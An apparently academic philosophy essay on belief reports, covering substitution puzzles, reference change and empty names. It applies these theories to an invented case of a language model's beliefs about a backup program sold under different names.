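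A speaker can report a belief without having a particular notion in mind. In Mark Twain's *The Prince and the Pauper*, Miles Hendon meets Prince Edward, who is dressed in rags, and doesn't bow. A reader can explain this by saying, "Miles did not believe that he was of royal blood", which is about the notion Miles formed when he saw the boy. The same reader can add that Miles believed that Edward Tudor was of royal blood, and both reports are true. The second may mean only that Miles had such a belief involving *some* normal notion of the prince, of the kind every sane adult in England had.

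On this theory, a belief sentence has no truth value by itself. Even the inference from "A believes that p" to "A believes that p" can fail, if the speaker means one notion the first time and another the second. Critics also object to letting context add to a sentence's content when no word in the sentence requires it. In the right circumstances, somebody could use "2 + 2 = 4" to tell a friend that they are going to the store, but the sentence plainly doesn't mean that. The rain example shows that sentences sometimes leave part of their content unspoken, but it doesn't show how much context can add.

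### Richard's rule: translation under standards set by context

Mark Richard avoids the unspoken element by treating "believes" itself as context-dependent. On his rule, "S believes that p" is true in a context if and only if the reporter's sentence p translates one of S's thoughts by the standards of that context. The standards limit which of S's representations each of the reporter's words can translate. When people discuss whom Lois would ask to lift a car, "Clark Kent" can translate only the representation that she expresses with "Clark Kent", so (1) is true and (2) is false. In the conversation about the disguise, the standards are looser, and "Superman" can translate that representation too.

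The theory runs into difficulty when the reporter is confused about the subject. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lois doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent. She thinks that Superman has met the criminal Lex Luthor and that Clark Kent has only read about him. She points at Luthor's picture and says that each of them believes that "he" is evil. She means "he" to translate a representation that comes from seeing Luthor when she reports Superman's belief, and one that comes from newspapers when she reports Clark Kent's.

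Since Superman and Clark Kent are the same person, no translation meets both restrictions. Everything she says in this conversation about what he believes of Luthor would then be false, which is too strict a result. Richard later proposed that a report in such a case is true if it is true on every way of resolving the conflict. Nelson replied that this still classifies some true reports as false.

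### Pierre and the phone booth

Kripke showed that the puzzle can arise even when no one swaps one name for another in a report. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French, hears wonderful things about a city called "Londres", and accepts "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to a dreary part of London and learns English from the people around him, without translating any of it. There he comes to accept "London is not pretty". He still accepts the French sentence, and never realises that "Londres" and "London" name the same city.

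"Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true by disquotation. A correct translation of a true sentence is also true, so Pierre believes that London is pretty. By disquotation in English, he also believes that London is not pretty. And because he rejects "London is pretty", it follows from the converse principle that he does *not* believe that London is pretty. Kripke concluded that the original puzzle cannot refute any particular theory of names, since the same contradictions follow without that theory.

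Frege's followers can say that "Londres" and "London" have different senses for Pierre. But then the English word in the report doesn't have the sense of the French word it translates, and they have to explain how the translated report can be true. Kripke's second example is harder for them because it involves no translation. Peter has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician, and doesn't realise that they are the same man. "Paderewski" is a single public name, presumably with a single public sense.

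Russellians accept that Pierre believes, in one way, that London is pretty and, in another way, that it isn't. They reject the claim that he does not believe that London is pretty. *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* notes that a popular reply to Kripke is that people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. For Crimmins and Perry, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true in a conversation about the stories he heard in France and false in one about his new home. On their view, disquotation and translation both fail as general principles because they treat sentences, rather than particular uses of them, as true or false. Richard's theory gives much the same result, since the standards for translating "London" change between the two conversations.

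The last two theories seem closest to how people would describe Pierre. Anyone who knew the story and was asked whether he believes that London is pretty would probably want to explain before answering.

Richard also invented a case in which the that-clause stays the same and only the description of the subject changes. A man is on the phone to a woman. Through his window, he sees a steamroller heading for a phone booth with a woman inside, and he waves to warn her. She is the woman he is talking to, but neither of them realises this. She tells him that a man is waving at her and that the man believes she is in danger. He agrees, saying, "The man watching you believes you are in danger." That seems true, yet he would deny "I believe you are in danger", although he is that man. Crimmins and Perry say that "I" directs attention to the notion behind his word "you", while "the man watching you"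 directs it to the notion that makes him wave.

### Revisionist reports

All these theories assume that the subject has some way of thinking about the thing the report is about. Blumberg and Lederman's *Revisionist reporting* (2020) describes reports that seem true even when the subject has no such way of thinking about it. Pete, a tennis expert, believes that every six-year-old can learn to play tennis in ten lessons. He has never heard of Ann, who is six. Her aunt Jane wants her to have lessons and tells Ann's father, "Pete believes Ann can learn to play tennis in ten lessons." Jane's report sounds fine, and not like a joke or a figure of speech.

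Blumberg and Lederman propose that such a report describes the subject's beliefs after a revision. Their rule is that "S believes that p" is true if and only if

Rev_S(Q) ⊆ p

Here Q is the true answer to some question that matters in the conversation, and p is the set of possible situations in which the that-clause is true. Rev_S(Q) is the set of situations that S's beliefs leave open once they are adjusted to fit Q. In Jane's case, the question is whether Ann is six. She is, and once Pete's beliefs are adjusted to fit that fact, they leave open only situations in which Ann can learn to play in ten lessons, so the report is true.

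Simply adding Q to the subject's beliefs would not work, because Q may contradict them. Suppose Pete thinks that a boy called Jonny is the only six-year-old. Adding the information that Ann is six would rule out every situation, so any report of what Pete believes about Ann would come out true, even that he believes she is an extraterrestrial. Revision avoids this by making him give up the belief about Jonny.

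Jane still can't say, "Pete believes Ann is six." Blumberg and Lederman explain this with a rule about when a report is appropriate, not when it is true. Unless the subject really has the belief, no part of the that-clause may follow from the added information alone. They think people use these reports as shorthand for what the subject would believe if he joined the conversation and knew what the speakers know. This also explains why some verbs don't allow such reports. Suppose John thinks that whoever is reviewing his paper is a bald man in his nineties. People who know that the reviewer is Bill can say, "John thinks that Bill is a bald man in his 90s." If John had only dreamed this about his reviewer, they couldn't say that he dreamed it about Bill.

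One objection is that Jane would take her statement back if somebody pointed out that Pete doesn't know Ann exists. Blumberg and Lederman reply that the same is true of reports that philosophers widely accept. Suppose a general thinks that the shortest man should charge first, and soldiers who know that Shorty is the shortest man say, "The general thinks Shorty should charge first." They would also take their statement back if somebody reminded them that the general doesn't know who the shortest man is. The reply shows that the two kinds of report should get the same treatment, but a sceptic could conclude that both are false.

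Blumberg and Lederman admit that the theory also doesn't predict which question a conversation will make relevant. Even so, the examples are good evidence that what people report with "believes" can differ from the state a psychologist would look for in the subject.

### Two names for one program

To apply these rules to a language model, we need something in it that could count as a way of thinking. The wording of the prompt, the language of the conversation and a pattern of activations are all candidates. Crimmins and Perry describe a notion as something that many beliefs about the same thing have in common. They leave open what a notion is made of, and allow that it might be the process behind an agent's disposition to have a specific "pattern of neural activation". This suits a model well, because its notion of Tarn could be whatever in the weights makes the name produce a certain pattern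 of activations, from which later layers retrieve what the model learned about the program.

Prompt wording is too fine a distinction to mark separate ways of thinking about something. If a model answers yes to "Does Tarn encrypt its backups?" and no to "Are Tarn's backups encrypted?", it is more reasonable to conclude that it has no stable belief than that it has two ways of thinking about Tarn. If each wording counted as a separate way of thinking, any inconsistency could be explained away. A difference in language is a better candidate, since a model could be in Pierre's position if what it learned from French text had no effect on its answers in English. But both languages might lead to the same internal pattern, and then different answers would need another explanation. Researchers could test this by altering the pattern that the French name produces and checking whether the English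 answers change.

Suppose that Tarn's makers also sell it to dentists as "Corrie". The software is identical. The model's training text included Tarn's manual, along with some forum posts that wrongly said Corrie stores its backups in plain text, and nothing in it connected the two names. The model recommends Tarn for medical records because of its encryption, and warns dentists that Corrie has none. Suppose also that each name produces its own pattern of activations, and that altering one pattern doesn't affect answers about the other name. (This case is invented, like the rest of the Tarn example.) Ines could then make two reports:

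(3) The model believes that Tarn encrypts its backups.

(4) The model believes that Corrie encrypts its backups.

If the model has beliefs at all, the theories give these verdicts:

| Theory | Report (3), "Tarn" | Report (4), "Corrie" |
|---|---|---|
| Frege | True | False, because the names have different senses |
| Russellian | True | True, but misleading |
| Hidden parameter | True if Ines means the notion behind "Tarn" | False if she means the notion behind "Corrie", true if she means the one behind "Tarn" |
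| Translation | True by ordinary standards | False if the standards keep the names apart, true if they only require the same program |
| Revisionist, adding that Corrie is Tarn | Depends on which claim the model would give up | True if it would give up the forum posts' claim, false if it would give up the manual's |

The most useful verdict on (4) depends on why someone is asking. If a dentist wants to know what the model will say about Corrie, (4) is a bad answer, even if Russellians are right that it is true. But an auditor might want to know whether the model has correct information about the program on the dentist's computer. Ines could reasonably answer, "Yes, it believes that this program encrypts its backups, but it knows it as Tarn." The hidden-parameter and translation theories can explain both answers.

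Those two theories make a report's truth depend on a conversation that later readers may not have seen. If Ines copies (4) into a written evaluation, its readers can't tell which notion she meant. Crimmins and Perry note that people resolve such doubts by adding how the subject would put the belief, or what evidence led to it. For a model, the report could include the name used in the prompt and the model's answer.

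The phone booth case has a counterpart too. Suppose a clinic and a dental practice use differently branded assistants that run on the same weights. Someone points at the dentist's backup program and says, "The clinic's assistant believes that this program encrypts its backups." That sounds true, but the same sentence about the dental assistant sounds false. If the believer is the set of weights, both reports are about the same believer and the same program, and they differ only in how they describe the believer. If each running conversation is a separate believer, there is no puzzle, because the two assistants can have different beliefs.

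Ines can test the revisionist verdicts by telling the model that Corrie is Tarn under another name and asking again whether Corrie encrypts its backups. She can repeat the test from the same starting point by opening a new conversation each time. With a person, we often have to guess what they would believe if they knew more, and once they have been told, we can't repeat the test from the same starting point. Ines's results still need careful interpretation, since the model may just give whichever answer the prompt seems to favour.

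Revisionist reports can also mislead people about what is inside a model. Suppose the model accepts that everything the company makes encrypts its backups, and the company releases a third program, Scree, after the model's training has ended. Ines can tell colleagues who know who makes Scree, "The model believes that Scree encrypts its backups." But a researcher might find no internal state that represents Scree, and a user who asks about it may be told that the model has never heard of it.

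## Belief reports when a word changes its reference

In variant two of the Tarn example, before Ines repeats her report, a second firm buys the name for a program that stores backups in plain text. The name has then been used for two different programs, unlike in the Corrie example, where a single program had two names. Whether Ines's second report is true depends on when a name stops standing for one thing and starts standing for another, and on whether the report uses "Tarn" in her sense or the model's.

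### How "Madagascar" became the name of an island

The second firm meant to give the name "Tarn" to a new product. But a name can also change its reference when everybody who uses it intends to keep its reference the same. The standard example comes from Gareth Evans's *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973). "Madagascar", or some earlier form of it, once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard from sailors and applied the name to the island it now refers to.

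The real history is more complicated. Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar revisited*, dates the decisive change to the sixteenth century, long after Polo. According to Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias came upon the island around 1500 and at first called it Saint Lawrence. His maps probably showed a large island labelled "Madagascar", but people only later applied that name to the island he had found. The example still works because it requires only a change that nobody intended.

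Polo and his readers intended to use the name as earlier speakers did, so on Kripke's account it should still stand for the mainland. Evans concluded that Kripke had put the causal link in the wrong place, and that a name stands for the *dominant source* of the information speakers associate with it. People's beliefs about Madagascar now come overwhelmingly from the island. Even if most of those beliefs were false, they would still be about the island.

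The University of Washington lecture notes *Evans* retell another of Evans's cases, in which a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his town. Fifty years later a stranger settles there as a hermit, and the surviving elders take him for Turnip. Younger people learn the name from them. The elders are mistaken about who the hermit is, but after they die, whom the name refers to depends on what they passed on. If they told plenty of stories about the youth, he may still be the dominant source, and the younger people would admit, on learning the facts, that the hermit isn't Turnip. If they passed on only the name, it now refers to the hermit. The notes criticize Evans for leaving "dominant source" vague. That is fair, but a vague condition may be right for a change of reference that has no exact date.

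Noonan's *The Problem of Reference Change* describes Kripke's own explanation. Suppose someone sees Jones raking leaves, takes him for Smith and says, "Smith is raking leaves." The speaker has a general intention to use "Smith" for Smith, and a specific intention to talk about the man with the rake. If a whole community makes this kind of mistake for long enough, the specific intention becomes a habit and overrides the general one. Michael Dummett objected that Kripke's account then explains very little, because it amounts to the claim that a name keeps its reference if speakers *succeed* in keeping it, which is true on any theory. Noonan thinks the problem is genuine and has no obvious solution for those who deny that descriptions fix reference. For Ines, it is enough that both Evans and Kripke allow a name to change its bearer gradually, without anyone noticing.

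Michaelson defends the causal theory by allowing that people can introduce a name without meaning to. On his view, later events can make an earlier utterance the start of a new practice, just as the later history of jazz made Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on "Heebie Jeebies" the first scat. So what someone referred to with "Tarn" in the months after the sale may depend on how people used the name later. Anyone who checked a belief report during those months would have lacked some of the relevant facts.

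### Slow switching

A thinker can also keep using the same word after moving to different surroundings. PhilPapers' *Externalism and Slow Switching* describes Oscar, who is secretly moved from Earth to Twin Earth. Just after the move, his word "water" still refers to H₂O. Externalists often say that after some years of drinking the local XYZ and talking to people about it, he means XYZ by the word, even though he has noticed neither the move nor any change in meaning.

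University of Notre Dame course notes on Tyler Burge's *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988) quote his remark that "the person would have no signs of the differences in his thoughts". Burge still held that Oscar knows, in one basic way, what he is thinking. When Oscar judges "I am thinking that water is wet", he uses the same concept he attributes to himself, so he can't get it wrong. But if somebody tells him he has moved between the planets several times, without saying when, he can't work out which liquid he was thinking about in a given year. Asking a model what it means by "Tarn" has the same limitation. It may describe the program in the manual correctly, but the description won't reveal whether other people now use the name for something else.

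In variant two, Ines may be the one whose word changes its reference. Suppose she never hears about the sale. At first she still means old Tarn. Over the year she installs the second firm's program, believing it to be an update, reads its documentation and discusses its faults with other users. By the end, new Tarn is the dominant source of what she associates with the name. The model's weights haven't changed, so the information in them still comes from old Tarn. Ines still intends to talk about the same program, but she may no longer be able to report the model's belief with the word "Tarn".

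### Words that hover between two things

For part of the year, "Tarn" may not clearly stand for either program. The philosopher Hartry Field analyzed such words in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), using the example of "mass" in Newtonian physics. Relativity distinguishes a body's relativistic mass, which increases with its speed, from its proper mass, which doesn't. Newtonians didn't make this distinction, and nothing in their use of the word settled which quantity they meant. Field said that their word *partially referred* to both.

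His test for sentences containing such a word is to assign it each candidate in turn. The sentence is true if it is true on every assignment, false if it is false on every assignment, and otherwise neither. Take these two Newtonian claims:

- A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity.
- A body's mass is the same for every observer.

The first claim is true of relativistic mass and false of proper mass, and the reverse holds for the second, so neither is true or false by itself. But their conjunction is false, because no single quantity satisfies both. The test can therefore give a definite answer about a combination of claims even when it gives none about the individual claims.

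Domosławski (2022), in *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes*, explains *supervaluationism*, a similar idea about vague words. If David is of medium height, he is tall on some acceptable ways of making "tall" precise but not on others, so "David is tall" is neither true nor false. Someone who is 200 cm is tall on all of them. Epistemicists reply that "tall" has a sharp boundary but we can't know where it is. An epistemicist about "Tarn" would say that the name passed from one program to the other at a definite moment that nobody could have identified.

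### Whose meaning counts

Ines's sentence is a same-words report, because its that-clause reuses the words the model would use. One possible rule is that such a report has the subject's meaning, so it is true if the subject believes what the words meant for the subject when it formed the belief. This rule is attractive because the report is supposed to be about the subject's mind, and because Ines's words would never go out of date.

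But it gives strange results with "Madagascar". Suppose a medieval sailor used the name for the mainland and accepted the sentence "You can walk from Madagascar to Egypt". Under this rule, a historian can truly write today, "The sailor believed that you can walk from Madagascar to Egypt." She can add that he was right. It should follow that you can walk from Madagascar to Egypt, which is false. To block the inference, a defender of the rule has to say that "Madagascar" refers to the mainland inside the that-clause and to the island outside it. Frege accepted a similar shift, but from a thing to a sense, not from one place to another.

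Under a second rule, a report is true if the subject believes what the that-clause means when the reporter uses it. The historian's sentence is then false, which seems right, since it makes a sensible sailor sound absurd. We treat reports across languages the same way. When an English speaker reports what a German believes, the English words have their English meanings, even if one of them sounds like a German word for something else.

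Under the reporter's rule, Ines can say something false by repeating a sentence that was true a year ago. If the rule requires *exactly* the same meaning, it may also make many ordinary reports false.

### When small differences in use change meaning

Domosławski uses the term *semantic plasticity* for the conjecture that even the smallest change in how people use a word slightly alters its meaning. Large changes in use can change a word's meaning, and any large change consists of many small ones. This suggests the conjecture but doesn't prove it, since a meaning could stay the same through many small changes and then jump. People might, for example, slowly become stricter about whether a program "encrypts its backups" if it leaves the file names readable. If each step altered the meaning of "encrypts", Ines's second report could be false even in variant one, where the name "Tarn" never changes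 its reference.

*Semantic Plasticity and Speech Reports* (Hawthorne and Dorr 2014) mainly discusses reports of what someone *would* have said, such as "If Sally were here, she would say that salad is delicious." Most meanings belong to a large family of very similar ones, and it is implausible that some members are much easier to express than others. So which member Sally would express seems to depend on tiny physical details, and we could hardly be confident that she would express exactly the one we mean.

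Dorr and Hawthorne (2011), in *Semantic Plasticity*, a talk on the same puzzle, make the argument precise. Take the claim that Nottingham is pretty far from Oxford, and consider all the variants of it that make its truth condition stricter or looser by up to one kilometre. There are uncountably many, one for every real number in the range. Now consider a suitable range of physically possible worlds, with a measure of how much of the range any set of worlds occupies. The argument has three premises:

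1. The family of variants is uncountable.
2. Either people assert every variant in a positive share of the worlds, or they assert each one in a share of zero.
3. In any one world, people assert only finitely many of the variants.

If every share were positive, infinitely many of the uncountably many shares would exceed some fixed fraction, such as a thousandth. Infinitely many sets larger than that would overlap in a finite range, so in some worlds people would assert infinitely many variants, which the third premise rules out. Each share is therefore zero, and a report that requires Sally to assert one exact variant would be true only by a coincidence with no measurable chance.

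The talk also covers reports about the past, such as "Five minutes ago, Sally said that salad was delicious". It goes through several ways out:

- **Context.** Perhaps "salad" works like "local". If Frank said he was going to a local bar, the report can mean local to him. But "local" can also mean local to the reporter, while nobody hears a second, false reading of the report about Sally. People also accept "There is a claim, namely that salad is delicious", which Sally would have argued for at any restaurant. That sentence seems to fix a single claim before it mentions the restaurants.
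- **Jumps.** In the *patchwork* model, a meaning stays constant across a range of times and situations and then jumps. That protects most reports, but it is hard to say why the boundaries fall where they do, or how a speaker could know that she isn't near one. Long reports are also at risk if different words jump at different times. If each of 200 words had an independent 1% chance of jumping within a year, the chance that none had would be about 13%.
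- **A hybrid.** Perhaps ordinary words jump while words such as "say" and "mean" vary continuously. This saves simple reports but not reports of reports, such as "Yesterday, I told her that Frank said she deserved a vacation."
- **Vague boundaries.** If it is vague where the jumps occur, the boundaries seem less arbitrary, but many reports are no longer definitely true. Letting each conversation settle the vagueness in its own way brings back the trouble with reports of reports.
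- **Multiplicity.** A speaker who utters one sentence asserts a vast number of very similar propositions. Yesterday's assertions and today's may then overlap heavily, although they are almost never exactly the same.

Dorr (2011), in *Propositional Profusion and Semantic Plasticity*, defends the last option and extends it to belief. Someone who believes that he is at least 2 metres tall usually also believes that he is at least 2.000001 metres tall, along with many other propositions that differ as little. So the third premise of the argument is false. But some of the propositions that a report of Sally's assertion could express will be false, because she asserted most of the family, but not all. Dorr replies that he doesn't assert the false ones, because he doesn't believe them.

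This requires speakers to be sensitive to differences that are not marked by separate words. Dorr and Hawthorne say that no "belief box" model can explain such sensitivity. On that model, believing something means having a representation of it stored in the right place. A representationalist who hopes to find one internal state for each proposition a language model believes would therefore have to revise the picture or choose another option.

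Multiplicity seems the best protection against small changes, since it explains why nobody worries about reports of what Sally said five minutes ago. A simpler rule would require only that the subject's belief be *close enough* to what the reporter means. Some looseness has independent support. Davies, in *A (contingent) content-parthood analysis of indirect speech reports*, starts from true reports whose that-clause differs in content from what the person said. But he observes that joining the that-clauses of such reports with "and" usually sounds wrong, so a report that is good enough on its own may be a poor premise for further reasoning.

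### The Tarn example before, during and after the change

Suppose that the model has beliefs and that its "Tarn" refers to old Tarn, as it would if models inherit reference from their training text. Then the model correctly believes that old Tarn encrypts its backups, and it has no belief about new Tarn. Ines's "Tarn" refers to old Tarn before the sale, partially refers to both programs during the change, and refers to new Tarn afterwards.

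Each cell of the table gives two truth values. The first is for Ines's report, and the second is for the belief that the report attributes to the model, whether or not the model has that belief.

| Rule | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's meaning | Report true, belief true | Report true, belief true | Report true, belief true |
| Reporter's meaning | Report true, belief true | Report neither, belief neither | Report false, belief false |
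| Multiplicity | Report true, belief true | Both true if Ines means only old Tarn, otherwise as in the row above | Report false, belief false |

The middle cell of the second row comes from Field's test. The truth values of both the report and the attributed belief depend on which program "Tarn" stands for. If it stands for the old program, both are true. If it stands for the new program, the report is false because the model has no belief about that program, and the attributed belief is false too.

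Even "The model believes that Tarn is a backup program" fails the test during this period. "Tarn is a backup program" is true on both assignments because both programs are backup programs, but the model has a belief about only old Tarn. Ines can still truly say, "The model does not *falsely* believe that Tarn encrypts its backups," because the model's belief about old Tarn is true and it has no such belief about new Tarn.

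The verdict on the right of the second row matters in practice because an evaluator who relies on Ines's second report will attribute to the model a false belief it doesn't have. The model's advice to a clinic is still dangerous, because the clinic will buy new Tarn. Someone who looks only for false beliefs could misidentify the cause of the danger, or miss the danger after finding that the model's belief about old Tarn is true.

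Multiplicity helps in the middle period because Ines, if she knows about the sale, can restrict "Tarn" to one of its current senses. It doesn't help once the old sense is no longer used, because the claims about the two programs are not minor variants of each other. For a similar reason, the close-enough rule gives the same verdicts as the reporter's rule, at least when the conversation is about which program protects a clinic's records. In a study of which brand names a model speaks well of, a looser standard might count the last report as true.

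The table's least secure assumption is that the model's own word keeps its reference. Evans's account supports this assumption, because the information in the weights still comes from old Tarn. But someone who thinks the speakers a model deals with now matter more could say that its word switches reference, as Oscar's does. Under the reporter's rule, Ines's last report would then be true and the belief false.

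### Reasoning across the change

Suppose that, after the sale, a user tells the model that her clinic makes its backups with Tarn, and the model reasons as follows:

1. Tarn encrypts its backups.
2. The clinic makes its backups with Tarn.
3. So the clinic encrypts its backups.

The model learned the first premise from texts about old Tarn. The second comes from the user, who means new Tarn. Each premise is true of the program it is about, but the conclusion is false. The argument looks valid because both premises use the word "Tarn", and the model cannot detect the difference in meaning by inspecting its own reasoning.

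Paul Boghossian raised this problem for externalism with a human example. A man remembers that Pavarotti once swam in a certain lake on Earth. He unknowingly moves to Twin Earth, and years later hears Pavarotti's double sing. He concludes that he has heard a singer who once swam in that lake. If his memory is about one man and his new belief is about the other, he has *equivocated*, using one word in two senses as if they were the same. People normally expect a careful thinker to be able to avoid simple logical mistakes by reflection alone, but it seems that this man can't if externalism is true.

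One reply depends on what happens to the old concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* distinguishes *conceptual replacement*, in which the new concept takes over completely, from *conceptual addition*, in which the thinker keeps the old concept and acquires another. If the new concept has also taken over in his memories, both premises are about the double. The argument is then valid, but its first premise is false because the double never swam in the lake. This reply avoids the equivocation, but it requires accepting that a change of surroundings can alter what a person remembers.

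Burge's notion of *preservative memory* fits conceptual addition better. Memory preserves the old content, even if the thinker can't distinguish the two concepts. An externalist can add that the man relies on his memory to determine whom he is reasoning about, much as "he" takes its reference from an earlier name. "The singer I heard is Pavarotti" is then a false claim about the original Pavarotti, and the argument is again valid. The man has made a factual mistake, as the elders did about the hermit. This reply is convincing where one premise clearly depends on the other, but less so where the argument just combines two beliefs about different men.

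An externalist may also accept that the man equivocates but deny that this makes him irrational, since he lacks information that he could not get by reflection. Many philosophers add that switching rarely or never happens in real life. However, Jackman's *Deference and Self-Knowledge* notes that others think it is fairly common, especially on accounts of content like Burge's. Appealing to rarity would be a poor defence when the reasoning is about products, because firms buy and reuse names.

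The second reply implies that Ines's last report could be true of the running instance but false of the weights. If the user's message fixes what "Tarn" stands for throughout the conversation, the model's first premise is a false claim about new Tarn. If the model relies on that premise, the instance believes something that was never in the weights.

### Repairing the report

Ines can date the name by writing, "The model believes that Tarn, as people used the name before the sale, encrypts its backups." The date shows which program she means without changing the rest of the report. But readers have to know what the name stood for then, and a gradual change like that of "Madagascar" has no exact date. Dating the name also doesn't account for a slow change in the meaning of "encrypts". And the added phrase describes how people used the name, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the model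 has a thought about the sale.

A report can also describe the program without using its name, as in "The model believes of the program the first company sold that it encrypts its backups." This de re report remains accurate after the sale, but a clinic wouldn't learn from it that the model will apply the belief to whatever a user calls "Tarn". The report also assumes that the model's word refers to old Tarn, which anyone who doubts that models inherit reference will dispute.

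Ines avoids that dispute if she quotes the sentence: "The model accepts 'Tarn encrypts its backups.'" She can check this report by asking the model, and the report predicts the model's answers well. However, readers can't tell from the quotation what the model believes or whether that belief is true. Quoting also makes models hard to compare, because another model that accepts the same sentence may mean a different program, and one that accepts only a German translation doesn't accept the quoted sentence. She could put only the name in quotation marks, as in "The model believes that 'Tarn' encrypts its backups." The quotation marks show that the word is the model's and not hers, but readers still have to find out what it stands for.

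A written evaluation can include both the sentence the model accepts and the source of the name: "The model accepts 'Tarn encrypts its backups.' It learned the name from the manual of the program that the first company sold." From this, a clinic knows what advice to expect and an auditor knows which program to check. Ines can write the second sentence only if she knows what was in the model's training text.

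## Belief reports when a word refers to nothing

In variant three of the Tarn example, nobody ever wrote the program, so "Tarn" is an empty term, a name or kind term that refers to nothing. Philosophers usually discuss such terms with an example from astronomy. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicted, and concluded that something unseen was circling the Sun inside it. Astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion without it. Consider two reports:

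(1) Le Verrier believed that Vulcan orbits the Sun.

(2) Le Verrier believed that Krypton orbits the Sun.

The first seems true. The second seems false, because Krypton is Superman's home planet, which comic-book writers invented long after Le Verrier's death. A good rule for belief reports should produce both results, even though neither planet exists.

### Four rules for empty names

On Frege's rule, (1) can be true while (2) is false, because "Vulcan" and "Krypton" contribute different senses to the reports, and a sense can exist without a referent. But Frege also held that a thought containing an empty name is neither true nor false, whereas Le Verrier's belief seems to have been false. It is also hard to say what the sense of "Vulcan" is. If it is the sense of "the planet that disturbs Mercury's orbit", nobody could coherently believe that Vulcan exists but is too light to disturb Mercury,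 yet an astronomer could easily have believed that.

Russellians can't appeal to senses, because on their view a name contributes only its bearer. In *Empty Names* (1993), David Braun argues that an empty name contributes nothing, and that the sentence expresses a *gappy proposition*, with an unfilled place where the planet should be:

⟨ ___ , orbiting the Sun ⟩

Braun counts this proposition as false and its negation as true, which gives the right result that Le Verrier was mistaken. Report (1) is true because Le Verrier accepted the gappy proposition. But if "Krypton" is also empty, "Krypton orbits the Sun" expresses the same proposition, so (2) is true as well. Braun can reply that Le Verrier believed it in a Vulcan way but not in a Krypton way, much as other Russellians say that Lois Lane believes one thing about one man in two ways. This reply is less convincing for empty names. Lois's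 two names refer to the same man, and a speaker may want to report what she believes about him, however she thinks of him. "Vulcan" and "Krypton" have nothing in common except that they are empty, so it is hard to imagine a conversation in which (2) would be worth saying.

R. M. Sainsbury takes a different approach in *Reference without Referents* (2005). For him the meaning of a name is a condition that a thing would have to meet to be its referent:

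For every x, "Vulcan" refers to x if and only if x is Vulcan.

Someone can know this condition even if nothing meets it. Sainsbury combines the idea with a *free logic*, which allows names that don't refer. In ordinary logic, "Vulcan is Vulcan" implies that something is Vulcan. In Sainsbury's logic, a simple sentence containing an empty name is false, and "Vulcan does not exist" is true. The natural rule for belief reports is that "S believes that a is F" is true if S has such a belief and the name in it has the same reference condition as the reporter's "a". Under this rule, (1) is true and (2) is false.

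Sainsbury can say that the two conditions differ, even though nothing meets either, because the names belong to different practices. Uses of "Vulcan" go back to nineteenth-century astronomers, and uses of "Krypton" to the comics. This fits well with the idea that speakers inherit names from one another, because speakers can pass on a name even if there is no planet it refers to. A remaining weakness is that the condition for "Vulcan" uses the name itself, so it can't explain the name to anyone who doesn't already understand it.

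The fourth solution is to deny that these names are empty. Kripke argues in *Reference and Existence* (lectures given in 1973 and published in 2013) that fictional characters are real but abstract things, which exist because people wrote stories. That would explain how critics can truly say that one character is more complex than another. Similarly, a mistaken theory can create a mythical planet. Kripke thought Le Verrier's use of "Vulcan" was empty and that only later speakers refer to the mythical planet. Nathan Salmon argues in *Nonexistence* (1998) that Le Verrier referred to it too, without realising what kind of thing it was. On Salmon's view, (1) is true because Le Verrier believed of this abstract object that it orbits the Sun, and (2) is false because Krypton is a different abstract object.

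It sounds absurd to say that a great astronomer thought an abstract object was orbiting the Sun. Salmon can reply that the report is de re. For example, a man who mistakes a coat on a hook for a burglar believes of the coat that it is about to attack him, without believing that coats attack people. However, the coat existed before the man's mistake, whereas on this view Vulcan exists only because of the mistake. The view also makes "Vulcan does not exist" false, so its defenders have to say that people who assert this mean something else, such as that Vulcan isn't a planet.

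Sainsbury's rule seems the best of the four, because it makes (1) true, (2) false, Le Verrier wrong and "Vulcan does not exist" true. A reporter can sometimes avoid the problem by leaving out the name. "Le Verrier believed that there was a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury" is true on every rule.

### Hob, Nob and a witch who doesn't exist

Leaving out the name doesn't help when two people have beliefs about the same non-existent thing. Peter Geach's example in *Intentional Identity* (1967) is set among villagers who believe in witches:

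(3) Hob thinks that a witch blighted Bob's mare, and Nob wonders whether she killed Cob's sow.

Sentence (3) can be true even though there are no witches, but it is hard to say what "she" contributes to its meaning. If (3) means that there is a witch whom both men are thinking about, it is false. If "she" is short for "the witch who blighted Bob's mare", Nob must have a thought about Bob's mare, but he may never have heard of it. If the second half means only that Nob wonders whether *some* witch killed the sow, the two men could be worrying about different witches, which (3) rules out.

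Salmon's simple answer is that both men are thinking about one mythical witch. Sainsbury could say that their thoughts belong to one practice. Either view needs a condition for two people to have the same witch in mind, and a common source is the most plausible candidate. If Hob read about the witch in the local newspaper and Nob heard about her from another reader, (3) is natural to say. But (3) seems false if each man made up a witch on his own, even if their descriptions match perfectly.

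The same condition matters for comparing language models. Suppose two models learned about Tarn from its manual. In variant three, someone can still truly report that one model believes a certain backup program encrypts its backups and that the other believes it is too expensive for a small clinic. But if each model makes up a program called "Brindle" in response to a leading question, their beliefs, if they have any, are not about the same program, even if their answers match word for word. An evaluator who sees only the answers can't tell these cases apart.

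### Priestley's air

Some terms are harder to classify because they seem to be empty in some uses and not in others. Joseph Priestley accepted the eighteenth-century theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston into the air. He heated a compound of mercury and produced a gas in which candles burned unusually well. He explained this by supposing that the gas had lost its phlogiston and could therefore absorb a lot more, so he called it "dephlogisticated air". Phlogiston does not exist, but the gas he produced was oxygen.

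In *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978), Philip Kitcher argues that different events can fix what different uses of one scientific term refer to, and he calls the set of these events the term's *reference potential*. On his account, Priestley referred to oxygen when he wrote that a mouse lived longer in dephlogisticated air than in common air, because he was talking about the gas in his vessel. But he referred to nothing when he used the term for whatever remains after phlogiston has left the air.

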